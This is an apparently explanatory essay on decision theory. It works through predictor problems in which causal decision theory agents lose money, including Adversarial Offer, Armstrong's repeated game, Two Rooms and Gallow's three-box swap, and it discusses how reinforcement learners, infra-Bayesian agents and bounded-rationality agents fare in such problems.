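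The defence works less well against a seller who can adjust her prize. With the same squared weights, a buyer in Adversarial Offer who thinks each box has a 50% chance of being full values a purchase at −$1 + 0.25 × $3, or minus 25 cents, and declines. But he will buy if he thinks either box has more than about a 58% chance of being full. A seller who is right 90% of the time can also get him to buy by raising the prize to $5. He then values buying the box he thinks more likely to be full at 25 cents or more, whatever he believes about her forecast, and she makes an average of 50 cents a sale. Caution raises the accuracy she needs for a reliable profit from just over 50% to just over 75%.

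### Regret, and which beliefs to use

The buyer regrets his purchase before he opens the box. Having bought B1, he thinks there is a 75% chance that it is empty and at least a 75% chance that B2 is full, so he would now rather have B2, just as he would rather have B1 if he had bought B2. Since he could foresee this regret, paying a dollar for either box seems strange. Some causal decision theorists, including Frank Arntzenius, count foreseeable regret against a choice.

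But regret doesn't favour declining, because the agent will immediately regret any of the three decisions, as *When to take one box, when to take two* points out. An agent who declines will think there is a 75% chance that the seller expected this and filled both boxes, so by CDT's standard he has passed up a purchase with an expected profit of more than $1.60. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, is relaxed about foreseen regret because no outright choice in an unstable problem is immune to it. The stronger objection to buying is that it loses money on average, while declining loses nothing.

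Armendt also replies to critics who say that CDT gives bad advice in unstable problems. The reply concerns Andy Egan's example of Mary, who is considering shooting her rival, Alfred. She is a good shot and doubts that she will go through with it, but she knows that most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that both prompts the attempt and spoils their aim. A miss would be very bad for her. At first she thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion and would hit him, so according to CDT she should shoot. Egan thinks shooting is plainly irrational, because it would be evidence that she has the lesion and will miss.

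According to Armendt, Egan judges CDT by advice based on beliefs that Mary held before she began to deliberate and no longer has. Once she finds herself inclined to shoot, she should conclude that she probably has the lesion, and given that belief, CDT recommends not shooting. If she then settles on not shooting, she has reason to think her aim is fine, and the advice may change again. On Armendt's view, the advice at each stage is right for the beliefs she has at the time.

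This is a good answer to Egan, but it doesn't help the buyer of boxes. Suppose he begins with the 70%, 20% and 10% probabilities above. He leans towards B2, takes this as evidence that the seller expected B2, and finds that B1 now looks better than before. Solomon describes such deliberation as a loop in which the agent works out which option looks best, becomes more confident of choosing it, revises its beliefs about the world, and repeats this until nothing changes. The loop drives the probability of taking the envelope to zero in The Frustrater and the probability of declining to zero in Adversarial Offer. The buyer ends up thinking that each box has a 50% chance of being full, so buying either one looks like an expected profit of 50 cents. Armendt's advice for such ties is to just pick one.

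Deliberation can lead Mary to beliefs on which CDT recommends not shooting. But the buyer will still buy however long he deliberates, even if he uses only his latest beliefs, because the proof that one box looks worth at least $1.50 holds whatever he believes about the seller's forecast. He would decline if he acted on the belief that whichever box he picks has only a 25% chance of being full, but CDT doesn't use that belief to rank the boxes.

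A buyer who keeps changing his mind may be hard to predict. *When to take one box, when to take two* develops this idea for a related problem, in which an agent can press a button to switch its tentative choice until a hidden timer runs out. A CDT agent keeps pressing, so its final choice is effectively random. Forbidding random choice would then amount to forbidding CDT. The paper raises but does not answer the question of whether this argument carries over to Adversarial Offer.

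If it does carry over, human buyers might be safe, although the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example of a buyer who would not be safe, a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has. She can run the program beforehand and see which box it buys, however many times it switches between boxes before settling on one.

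## Repeated wagers and whether the loser learns

A buyer who loses a dollar in Adversarial Offer might blame bad luck, but one would expect him to stop buying if he kept losing to the same seller. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a repeated game to argue that a follower of CDT would never stop.

In each round the agent says "zero", says "one" or leaves at no cost. A predictor forecasts which number the agent will say. If the forecast is right, the agent loses $1 and faces another round. If it is wrong, the agent gains $3 and the game ends. (Armstrong states the stakes in utility, but dollars work equally well.) The predictor may even make its forecast after the agent has spoken, provided it doesn't use what the agent said, since CDT requires only that the act not influence the forecast.

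### Why CDT keeps playing

Let p be the agent's probability that the predictor expected "zero". If p is at least one half, the agent can say "one" and give itself at least an even chance of winning. If p is below one half, it can say "zero" and do better than even. The round is therefore worth at least

0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1

while leaving is worth nothing, so the agent plays. After a loss it may revise p, but the calculation works for every value of p, so it plays again. Against a perfect predictor it loses $1 a round for ever. Armstrong expects followers of EDT or functional decision theory to find out within a few rounds that they can't trick the predictor, and to leave.

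An imperfect predictor eventually makes a mistake and pays out. If it is right with probability q in each round, the agent loses q/(1 − q) rounds on average before it wins, so its average result is

$3 − $1 × q/(1 − q)

| Predictor's accuracy | Average number of lost rounds | Agent's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +$2 |
| 75% | 3 | $0 |
| 80% | 4 | −$1 |
| 90% | 9 | −$6 |
| 99% | 99 | −$96 |

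With these stakes, the predictor must be right more than 75% of the time to make money on average. A less accurate predictor could offer a smaller prize, since CDT will play for any prize above $1. Individual results also depend heavily on luck. At 90% accuracy, 27% of agents win within three rounds and come out ahead, while 66% lose at least four rounds first and end up behind.

In Armstrong's argument, the agent values one round at a time. An agent that looks further ahead knows that a loss leads to another round. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, CDT treats the agent's later decisions like any other uncertain fact, so the agent can use the predictor's known accuracy to value later rounds. Suppose the accuracy is 90% and the agent expects to play until it wins. It then values the later rounds at −$6. If it gives itself an even chance of winning the present round, playing is worth 0.5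 × $3 + 0.5 × (−$1 − $6), or −$2, and it should leave. But if it expects to leave after this round, the round is worth $1 again and it should play. An agent that goes on losing to a perfect predictor is therefore most naturally one that looks only one round ahead, or one that keeps playing because it always expects to stop soon.

### Where the record of losses drops out

Armstrong concludes that a CDT agent can never learn that the predictor is good at predicting *it*, although it has no trouble believing that the predictor can read everybody else. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the agent can count its own losses. Suppose it has played many rounds against a 90% predictor and has said each number half the time. Its record looks like this:

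| | Predictor expected "zero" | Predictor expected "one" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent said "zero" | 45% of rounds | 5% of rounds |
| Agent said "one" | 5% of rounds | 45% of rounds |
| Total | 50% | 50% |

In each of the first two rows, the predictor was right nine times in ten. A CDT agent can believe this and can bet on it with a bystander. An EDT agent also uses the rows to decide what to say. Given that it says "zero", it has a 10% chance of winning, so the round is worth 0.1 × $3 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.60. The same is true of "one".

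CDT uses the column totals, because the probability in its calculation is the one the agent holds before updating on its own decision, as Oesterheld and Conitzer specify for the buyer of boxes. The agent adds the 45% and the 5% in each column, which removes the connection between its choices and the forecasts. The result is a 50% chance that the predictor expected "zero", so each number looks worth $1. The agent has learned that it is predictable, but it does not use that knowledge when it ranks its options.

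More experience doesn't help the agent, because the shares of rounds in which the predictor expected "zero" and "one" always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. A lopsided record makes the agent more willing to play. If it has said "zero" in 90% of past rounds, the predictor has expected "zero" in about 82% of them. The agent may infer that it has an 82% chance of winning with "one", which would give the round an expected value of $2.28. If the predictor is as accurate as before, the actual expected value is still minus 60 cents.

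Repetition also weakens the excuse that the predictor knew more, because after a few hundred rounds the agent can see from its own record that playing loses money. A causal decision theorist can still point out that in every round one of the two numbers would have won, but the agent loses nine times in ten.

### Would a sensible agent notice?

Some critics think Armstrong's agent is a straw man. They say it has a false causal model, and that a competent follower of CDT would look for a better model after losing ninety wagers in a hundred. It might conclude, for example, that the predictor detects the agent's intention, which also produces the act. If the agent can control its intention, it can influence the forecast, and CDT will take that into account. Another critic expects the predictor's accuracy to fall over time, because an agent that reacts to its own predictability would become harder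 to predict.

The reply about intentions works only if the agent forms its intention before the predictor makes its forecast, because a later intention cannot influence the forecast. The agent also cannot become unpredictable to an opponent who can run its program beforehand, and the buyer in Adversarial Offer has the same problem.

Armstrong later designed an agent that does learn. It considers several causal diagrams, including ones with an arrow from its own choice to the predictor's forecast, and adopts whichever best predicts what it observes. After a few rounds, it finds that a diagram with this arrow predicts better. It then ranks its options as CDT usually does, concludes that whatever it says will cause a matching forecast, and leaves. The method is slow because the agent must either play some losing rounds itself or first learn that what happens to similar agents is evidence about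 its own situation.

The critics are therefore right that an agent which learns its causal model from experience would stop playing. But Armstrong's second agent treats yesterday's forecast as something that today's choice influences. In ordinary physical terms this is false. Two-boxers reject the same assumption in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that accepts it will take one box. A causal decision theorist can escape the repeated game in this way only by reading "influence" so broadly that CDT no longer disagrees with EDT about predictors.

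### What reinforcement learners do

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward after each action. In the simplest version, the program keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action, and mostly takes the action with the highest average. Such a program would soon leave Armstrong's game, because against a 90% predictor its averages for "zero" and "one" would both approach minus 60 cents a round, while its average for leaving would be zero. It has no theory of causes that would lead it to use the totals of the table, so it uses the rows.

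In an early experiment along these lines, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen ran unmodified learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma (*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016). The algorithms ended up with the solution that maximises expected utility.

The result changes if the predictor forecasts the agent's probabilities instead of its actual choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) considers this version more realistic for AI systems, because someone with a program's source code may know how often it takes each action without knowing what it will do this time. The paper agrees that if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary one for a learner.

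In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the agent's own probability x of one-boxing, and two-boxing always adds 5. One-boxing yields 10x on average and two-boxing yields 10x + 5. An agent that one-boxes with probability x averages 5 + 5x, so always one-boxing is best and earns 10. But a learner that tries both actions finds that two-boxing pays 5 more at any given x. It shifts towards two-boxing, which lowers x and the average payoff of both actions. If it settles on a policy, it always two-boxes and earns 5.

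Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem about learners that estimate a value for each action, that end up almost always taking the action with the highest estimate, and whose estimates become accurate if their behaviour settles down. Such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable choice, which is one that still looks best by CDT's standard once the agent is sure of making it. The learner never applies CDT, but it behaves as if it did because the predictor responds to the learner's general tendency, while the learner's experiments vary only the single act. A learner that stops experimenting early enough can get stuck on one-boxing, which happens to earn more in this problem.

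A ratifiable choice always exists if the rewards change smoothly with the agent's probabilities, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable choice is to go to each city with probability one half. Many simple learners take the action that looks best and only occasionally choose at random, so they never mix evenly and never settle. Bell and colleagues also tested a learner that mixes more smoothly and becomes gradually less random. They gave it a lopsided version of the problem in which an agent who goes to Aleppo as predicted still earns 5. The ratifiable choice there, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 trials for each rate at which the randomness fell, and measured success after 5,000 rounds. The learner reliably found the right mixture if its randomness fell slowly enough.

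The learning agents did worse at a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, and no policy does better. But paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock, so this policy is not ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which loses an average of 3 a round. In the published runs, five for each of two kinds of learner, the agents drifted from one favourite move to the next without settling. Bell and colleagues suspect that the agents would never settle, but have not proved it.

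These learners earn less than they could, but that doesn't necessarily mean anyone has exploited them. Bell and colleagues also mention a different kind of learner, which assigns values to whole policies. Earlier work usually finds that such learners come to use the policy with the highest expected reward by EDT's standard.

### Scoring a learner that its opponent can read

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned. The usual calculation assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) rejects that assumption for opponents who adapt to the learner. It uses *policy regret*, which compares the learner's earnings with what each policy would have earned given how the opponent would have responded to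 it.

A version of Armstrong's game that continues after a win shows the difference. Suppose an agent has said each number 500 times and lost all 1,000 rounds to a perfect predictor. Against the same list of forecasts, an agent that always said "zero" would have won 500 rounds and lost 500, for a profit of $1,000. By the usual measure, then, the agent's mistake was to vary its answers. But the predictor would have forecast "zero" every time against an agent that always said "zero", and taken $1,000 from it too. The best fixed policy was to leave at once and lose nothing, so the policy regret is $1,000. The usual measure assumes, as CDT does, that the forecasts would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently.

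### Preparing for the worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent considers some possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working learner of this kind for simple one-step problems.

The researchers tested the agent on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, and its accuracy ranges from 50% to 100%. One-boxing is the better policy when accuracy is above 55%. The agent one-boxed above that threshold and two-boxed below it, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the best possible. This is weak evidence about learning, because the researchers gave the agent the payoffs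 and the predictor's accuracy, which left it nothing to discover. They did not run a CDT agent for comparison, but argued from the theory that one would take both boxes.

In another of their experiments, the agent does learn, though it faces no predictor. It chooses repeatedly between two arms. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the second with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first arm also has some chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The ordinary Bayesian agents in the table below start with a probability, which may be badly wrong, and choose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret here is how much less reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy for someone who knows which world it is.

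| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protects an agent whose beliefs about its environment are badly wrong, but it costs the agent money when the environment is safe. The same trade-off would arise in Armstrong's game. An agent that had no coin to toss and judged each number by its worst case would expect to lose $1, so it would leave. Leaving would protect it from a perfect predictor, but it would also mean turning down an average gain of $2 from someone who was guessing.

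### Losing some money, but not without limit

Requiring a learner never to lose anything is unreasonable, because it has to try things to find out how they turn out. Two theories use a weaker requirement instead.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to beliefs about mathematics. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as the prices at which it will buy or sell shares that pay $1 if a statement is true. A reasoner that hasn't yet found a proof will sometimes sell a share in a theorem too cheaply, which violates the traditional ban on Dutch books. The paper requires only that no trader can make unlimited profits from the reasoner while risking a limited amount, if the trader's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days. It proves that a computer program can meet this standard.

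The standard can be met even for a statement that resembles a predictor, such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the sentence is true and buyers make money, while at 50 cents it is false and sellers do. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, the reasoner would have no safe price. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, as if the trader saw prices only to a limited precision. A trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between.

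Their program forms beliefs but makes no decisions, and the guarantee can take a very long time to have any effect. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to choices. Its test case is a simplified Adversarial Offer. One option always pays ½, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its program would know which option it would take and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. The theory therefore describes an agent that learns over many rounds.

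The agent makes a choice in each round and estimates its reward. It also considers a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory sets two requirements:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if its shortfall in those tests grows without limit.

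The hypothesis "choose the safe option and get ½" is always correct, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least ½, and to avoid overestimating, the agent must receive at least ½ on average. The risky option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

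Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same for any sequence of problems in which the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed payoff. Its average reward will eventually be at least the average guaranteed payoff. If someone offered Armstrong's game repeatedly, leaving would guarantee zero, so the agent's average loss would approach zero, even against a perfect predictor. These agents also learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem, and in simple cases their choices generally match EDT's.

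The guarantee covers the average per round, not the total. Some hypothesis will always predict a reward of 1 for taking the risky option, and the agent must keep testing that prediction forever, losing ½ each time. Its total losses therefore grow without limit, although they can grow very slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that gives each hypothesis a small allowance to bid for control of the next choice, and the total allowance limits how far the agent can overestimate its rewards. Under their example rule, the total allowance is about 12 after a thousand rounds and about 24 after a million, where the agent can earn at most 1 per round.

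## Paying to avoid one's own later choice

A CDT agent that can foresee its own bad purchases may pay to prevent them. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this foresight to turn the average loss in Adversarial Offer into a certain loss.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add a choice before the buyer is offered the boxes, because the simplest scheme, which adds one afterwards, fails. A CDT buyer regrets his purchase at once, so the seller could then let him undo it for a small fee, leaving him with no box and slightly less money. But a buyer who knows the rules may foresee that he will pay the fee and so not buy a box at all.

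In the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller predicts on Sunday what the buyer will choose when she offers him the usual two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells him that she won't offer him the boxes if he pays her $0.20. She does not try to predict whether he will pay. He knows all the rules, but on Monday he can't commit to a choice for Tuesday.

He can keep all his money by refusing both offers, but under CDT he pays on Monday. He knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and so will buy a box if he sees the boxes, though he may not know which one. Since he is not making that purchase now, CDT treats it as an uncertain event, and he values it as a bystander would, at minus 25 cents. Paying 20 cents to avoid it is 5 cents better, but makes him certain to be 20 cents poorer. Philosophers call this sophisticated choice, which means predicting one's own later choice and deciding what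 to do now on that basis.

The seller doesn't need to be a perfect predictor, because the buyer will pay any fee smaller than the loss he expects. If she is right 55% of the time and the prize is $2.10, he expects to lose 5.5 cents, so she can charge him 5. Her profit from selling boxes would depend on luck, but she keeps the fee from every customer even if Sunday's forecast was wrong, because the buyer never opens a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in the original version she would prefer him to refuse to pay the fee, because she expects to make 25 cents from him on Tuesday.

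### What changes between Monday and Tuesday

Suppose the buyer thinks he is equally likely to buy either box, and that the seller expected him to buy one of them. His beliefs are then the same on both days:

| | Seller expected B1 | Seller expected B2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| He buys B2 | 12.5% | 37.5% |

On Monday the buyer adds the probabilities of the two cases in which the seller is right and finds a 75% chance that he will buy an empty box, so he expects a purchase to lose him 25 cents. On Tuesday he uses each box's column total from the same table and finds an even chance that the box holds $3, so he expects to gain 50 cents.

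This makes one defence of CDT harder to maintain. In the one-stage offer, a causal decision theorist can say that critics find an expected loss only because they use EDT's probabilities. Here, on Monday, the CDT buyer himself calculates the same expected loss, and paying leaves him 20 cents poorer whichever probabilities are used.

Defenders of CDT can reply that a sensible agent may value a choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends paying to commit oneself to one-boxing before the predictor has examined the agent, but two-boxing afterwards. Most decision theorists don't hold this against CDT, because the agent can influence the contents of the box only at the earlier time. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that explanation and note that EDT has similar reversals when an agent gets to see what the boxes contain. But they argue that no such event separates Monday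 from Tuesday, since the seller has already made her forecast and the buyer learns nothing relevant in between. His valuation changes only because the choice is no longer in the future.

This seems to be the right answer to the defence. However, Oesterheld and Conitzer are cautious about cases with several decisions and think philosophers need to do more work on what such cases prove. Someone who ignored all of these cases would still have to deal with the one-stage offer.

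A different defence is that the buyer cannot choose "refuse both offers" on Monday. A post on Schwarz's blog, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, argues that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like those of another agent. Two people who each do the best they can may reach a result that is worse for both, and on this view the same can happen to one person choosing at two different times.

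This defence justifies Monday's payment. A man who expects to waste 25 cents tomorrow, and can't stop himself, does well to spend 20 cents today to prevent it. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that Monday's reasoning doesn't cause the problem. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. But the defence doesn't extend to Tuesday's purchase, which the buyer does control when he makes it.

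In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right, but he denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends it. On the version he prefers, an agent may make only ratifiable choices. Neither buying a box nor declining is ratifiable, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit from the boxes and has no reason to pay on Monday.

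If the agent can foresee her later choice, there is no stable choice or stable state of indecision. Schwarz suggests that declining is intuitively better than buying, in which case the problem disappears. Alternatively, the norms of rationality may not settle what to do, and then someone who expects to buy a box, "stupidly", should pay the 20 cents to avoid doing so. But the intuition in favour of declining doesn't come from CDT's calculation, which favours buying even for someone who is about to decline.

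### Two Rooms

In Spencer's Two Rooms, an agent who enters Room 1 gets $35. An agent who enters Room 2 faces The Frustrater, where it can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together hold $100. A CDT agent chooses Room 1, although it could enter Room 2 and take the envelope.

The agent leaves with $35 more than it brought, so it has not been exploited in the sense of losing money. But in the version of The Frustrater where the agent already owns the $40 and a seller offers it either box for that sum, the seller could also charge it $5 not to make the offer. As with the Monday offer, where the sums were smaller, the agent would pay, for the same reason that it chooses Room 1.

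In Spencer's argument, a decision *forces* an amount if the agent knows every available option would yield it, and *guarantees* an amount if the agent knows of a particular option that would yield it. Room 1 forces $35 and Room 2 guarantees $40. Under his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to one that forces a smaller amount.

He derives it from the principle that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. A room containing only the $40 envelope is better than Room 1. Adding the two boxes turns it into Room 2, and the extra options can't make it worse for someone who will choose well, so Room 2 is also better than Room 1. The principle applies only to perfectly rational agents who expect to remain so. If a brain lesion makes someone pick the worst option in certain situations, that person has good reason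 to avoid those situations.

Spencer says that an agent *embodies* CDT if it knows that it always chooses an option CDT recommends. He then argues from two premises:

1. If CDT is true, an agent who embodies CDT strictly prefers Room 2 to Room 1.
2. An agent who embodies CDT strictly prefers Room 1 to Room 2.

Together they imply that CDT is false. The first follows from the Guaranteed Principle, because if CDT is the correct account of rationality, an agent who embodies it is rational.

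The second premise needs a calculation. The agent is certain that it would take one of the boxes in Room 2. If the Frustrater is almost perfect, the box would almost certainly be empty, so entering is worth close to nothing. Spencer also gives figures for a less reliable predictor:

| What the boxes hold | Agent's probability | What the agent would then get on average |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in A | 40% | $20, because it has a 20% chance of taking A |
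| $100 in B | 40% | $20, because it has a 20% chance of taking B |
| $50 in each | 20% | $50 |

Entering Room 2 is therefore worth 0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26, still well below $35. On these figures, the Frustrater predicts correctly only 64% of the time.

Spencer expects some one-boxers to reject the Guaranteed Principle itself because it resembles the reasoning that leads to two-boxing, but he points out that defenders of CDT can't object on those grounds.

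The second premise can also be disputed in other ways. If the agent could choose a room and a box in a single act, it would compare $35 with the value of each box. By CDT's standard, at least one box is worth $50 or more, so the agent would enter Room 2 and obey the principle. Spencer answers that an agent at the door can only choose a door. Some causal decision theorists have since tried to repair the theory by letting the agent evaluate whole plans.

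The value of entering Room 2 also depends on how CDT calculates it. Some versions evaluate an act by moving the probability of each possible world to similar worlds where the act is done. An agent that thinks it will choose Room 1 must then decide which box to imagine itself taking in Room 2. If it divides the probability equally between the boxes, whatever they hold, and the Frustrater is almost perfect, entering looks worth about $50 when the agent is sure it won't enter and almost nothing when it is sure it will. The two rooms look equally good when the agent thinks it has about a 30% chance of entering Room 2. Spencer grants that his second premise may fail on this approach, but the agent can still end up indifferent between the rooms, and the Guaranteed Principle requires a strict preference for Room 2.

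Solomon replies that a cautious follower of CDT can take the envelope, expect to do so, and therefore enter Room 2. As in The Frustrater, this works for some beliefs and some degrees of caution. Solomon admits that this reply doesn't help causal decision theorists who think such caution is irrational. They also can't easily explain away the appeal of Room 2 as a dislike of risk, because Room 1 is perfectly safe.

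Spencer argues that the agent's mistake is being disposed to take a box once inside Room 2. He doesn't criticise the agent for staying out, since $35 is better than an empty box. A rational agent would expect to take the envelope and would not need to protect itself from its own later choice.

### Why Spencer does not appeal to exploitation

Spencer thinks that even perfectly rational agents can be diachronically exploitable, so he doesn't make the more direct argument that CDT is false because its followers are exploitable. He calls an agent diachronically exploited if it takes a sequence of options that it knows will yield a particular sum when another available sequence would have ensured a larger one. A CDT agent in Two Rooms is exploited in this sense because it ends up with $35 when it could have had $40.

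A two-stage case he calls Ahmed's Insurance convinced him. In it, a CDT agent may lock in a loss when it could have locked in a gain. He treats the agent at each stage as a separate player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which one act is best for each player whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither chose it. The choice at each stage seems rational to him, so he doesn't think the combined result shows that either was wrong.

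Two Rooms can't be excused in this way, because the agent's preferences at the door and inside the room don't conflict. Suppose the agent thinks A and B are equally likely to hold the $100. By CDT's standard, Room 1 is worth $35, and Room 2 is worth $40 if the agent then takes the envelope or $50 if it takes either box. The agent takes the $35 even though, both at the door and inside, it ranks every option in Room 2 above Room 1.

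The same test can be applied to the Monday offer. Suppose the buyer gives each box an even chance of being full. By CDT's standard, paying is then worth minus 20 cents, refusing both offers is worth nothing, and refusing the first but buying a box is worth 50 cents. His valuations are the same on both days, but he still pays on Monday because he doesn't believe the purchase will turn out as well as CDT's calculation for Tuesday implies.

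### Three boxes and a $60 swap

In Adversarial Offer and Two Rooms, the agent foresees that it will choose between boxes and that its choice will look wrong as soon as it has made it. A defender of the agent's decision theory can blame the loss on this instability, as Schwarz does. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a loss that doesn't depend on it.

An agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor has put $100 in one, a bill for $100 in another and nothing in the third, according to which box it expected the agent to end up with:

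| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| End up with A | $0 | −$100 | +$100 |
| End up with B | +$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| End up with C | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |

The forecast is right 80% of the time, and each of the two possible errors has a 10% chance. The agent tells an assistant which box to fetch. Suppose the agent asks for A. The assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60, but will not fetch C.

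The agent now knows that it will end up with A or B, so there is only a 10% chance that the predictor expected C. If the predictor expected A or B, box B is worth $100 more than A. If it expected C, B is worth $200 less. The average advantage of B is therefore

0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70

CDT recommends the swap because it looks $70 better than keeping A and costs only $60. The $70 advantage doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to accept. An agent that intends to keep A thinks B probably holds $100, while an agent that intends to swap thinks A probably holds the bill. Swapping therefore still looks $10 better after the fee, even once the agent has decided to do it.

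The boxes are symmetrical, so an agent that first asked for B would pay to swap it for C, and one that asked for C would pay to swap it for A. Knowing about the swap in advance doesn't help, because the agent will later pay to exchange whichever box it picks first.

After paying, the agent has an 80% chance of an empty box, a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of the bill. The box is worth nothing on average, so the agent has an expected loss of $60. It could have had the same box for free by asking for it first and refusing to swap. An agent that did that would finish exactly $60 better off than one that paid, whatever the predictor had forecast.

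Gallow works through the case of a perfect predictor in the comments on Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. If x is the agent's probability of keeping its first box, keeping it is worth 100x − 100 and swapping is worth 100x − 60. CDT again recommends the swap, and the agent now loses $60 for certain.

A CDT agent will even pay to change the order in which it considers the boxes. In another of Gallow's cases, the agent can take A immediately, or decline it and choose between B and C. It knows it would choose C, and by CDT's standard A is better than C, so it takes A. For $60, it can instead start with B, which it can take immediately or decline to choose between A and C. It knows it would choose A, and by the same standard B is better than A, so it takes B. The agent pays the $60 to get B instead of A, although it could have got B for free by declining A and then choosing B.

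### Gallow's defence and Schwarz's alternative

Gallow, an unorthodox causal decision theorist, accepts that an agent in this position should pay. He doesn't use the usual reply to "Why ain'cha rich?", because someone who refused the swap would do better in exactly the same environment. He compares the agent at different times to separate people who can't bind one another. Each does what is best in its own situation, but together they waste money. Gallow calls this an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons", after herders who can ruin a shared pasture even though each acts reasonably. An agent that could bind its later self would avoid the loss.

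Schwarz agrees that rational choices can add up to a bad result, but he doesn't think this is an example. He argues that a tragedy of the commons can't arise among people who all care only about the total good, and at both stages Gallow's agent cares only about its total payoff. This objection may be too quick, because choices made with the same goal can still conflict. In Spencer's analysis of Ahmed's Insurance, the agent wants as much money as possible at both stages, but its choices conflict because its beliefs change in between.

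Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the setup favours EDT agents. Suppose the predictor is perfect and two agents each ask for A. The EDT agent will keep it, so the predictor has left A empty. The CDT agent will swap it for B, so the predictor has put the bill in A and left B empty. When the assistant offers the swap, only the CDT agent is holding a bill for $100, so it is right to think that it gains by swapping.

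The comparison explains why the swap looks attractive, but it is weaker than the original reply about Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer finds less money in the boxes. In this case, both agents find $100, a $100 bill and an empty box, and both can keep whichever box they ask for. Schwarz concedes that CDT agents don't strictly have worse options at the first stage, and he too finds it odd that someone would pay $60 to exchange whatever box they have just chosen.

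He also notes that the case requires the predictor to foresee which box the agent will pick first. The three boxes are on a par, and by his standard no first choice is stable. If the predictor can't foresee the pick, all three forecasts are equally likely and B is worth no more than A on average. CDT then recommends keeping A, so an agent that can pick unpredictably is safe.

Gallow's other reply is that EDT agents also end up predictably poorer in some sequences of choices. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, presents a sequence in which they do worse than CDT agents. Critics have also charged both EDT and CDT with dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent's plans conflict with its later choices. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues more generally that, under the assumptions about knowledge that support those charges, every theory that satisfies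 two attractive postulates has a similar problem.

These results count against treating inconsistency over time as a special defect of CDT, but they don't show that paying for the swap is sensible. They also limit what causal decision theorists can say against EDT. Gallow acknowledges that anyone who excuses the $60 must give up Wells's argument against EDT, which is that its followers predictably earn less in a sequence of choices.

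## Side bets that lock in a loss

In Gallow's three-box case, the agent is certain to lose money only if the predictor is perfect. Arif Ahmed, a Cambridge philosopher who defends EDT, found a way to make a loss certain even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. The agent makes a choice much like the one in Newcomb's problem, then bets on whether the predictor foresaw it. If the bet wins when the boxes turn out badly and loses when they turn out well, the agent's total can be the same either way.

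### Ahmed's Insurance

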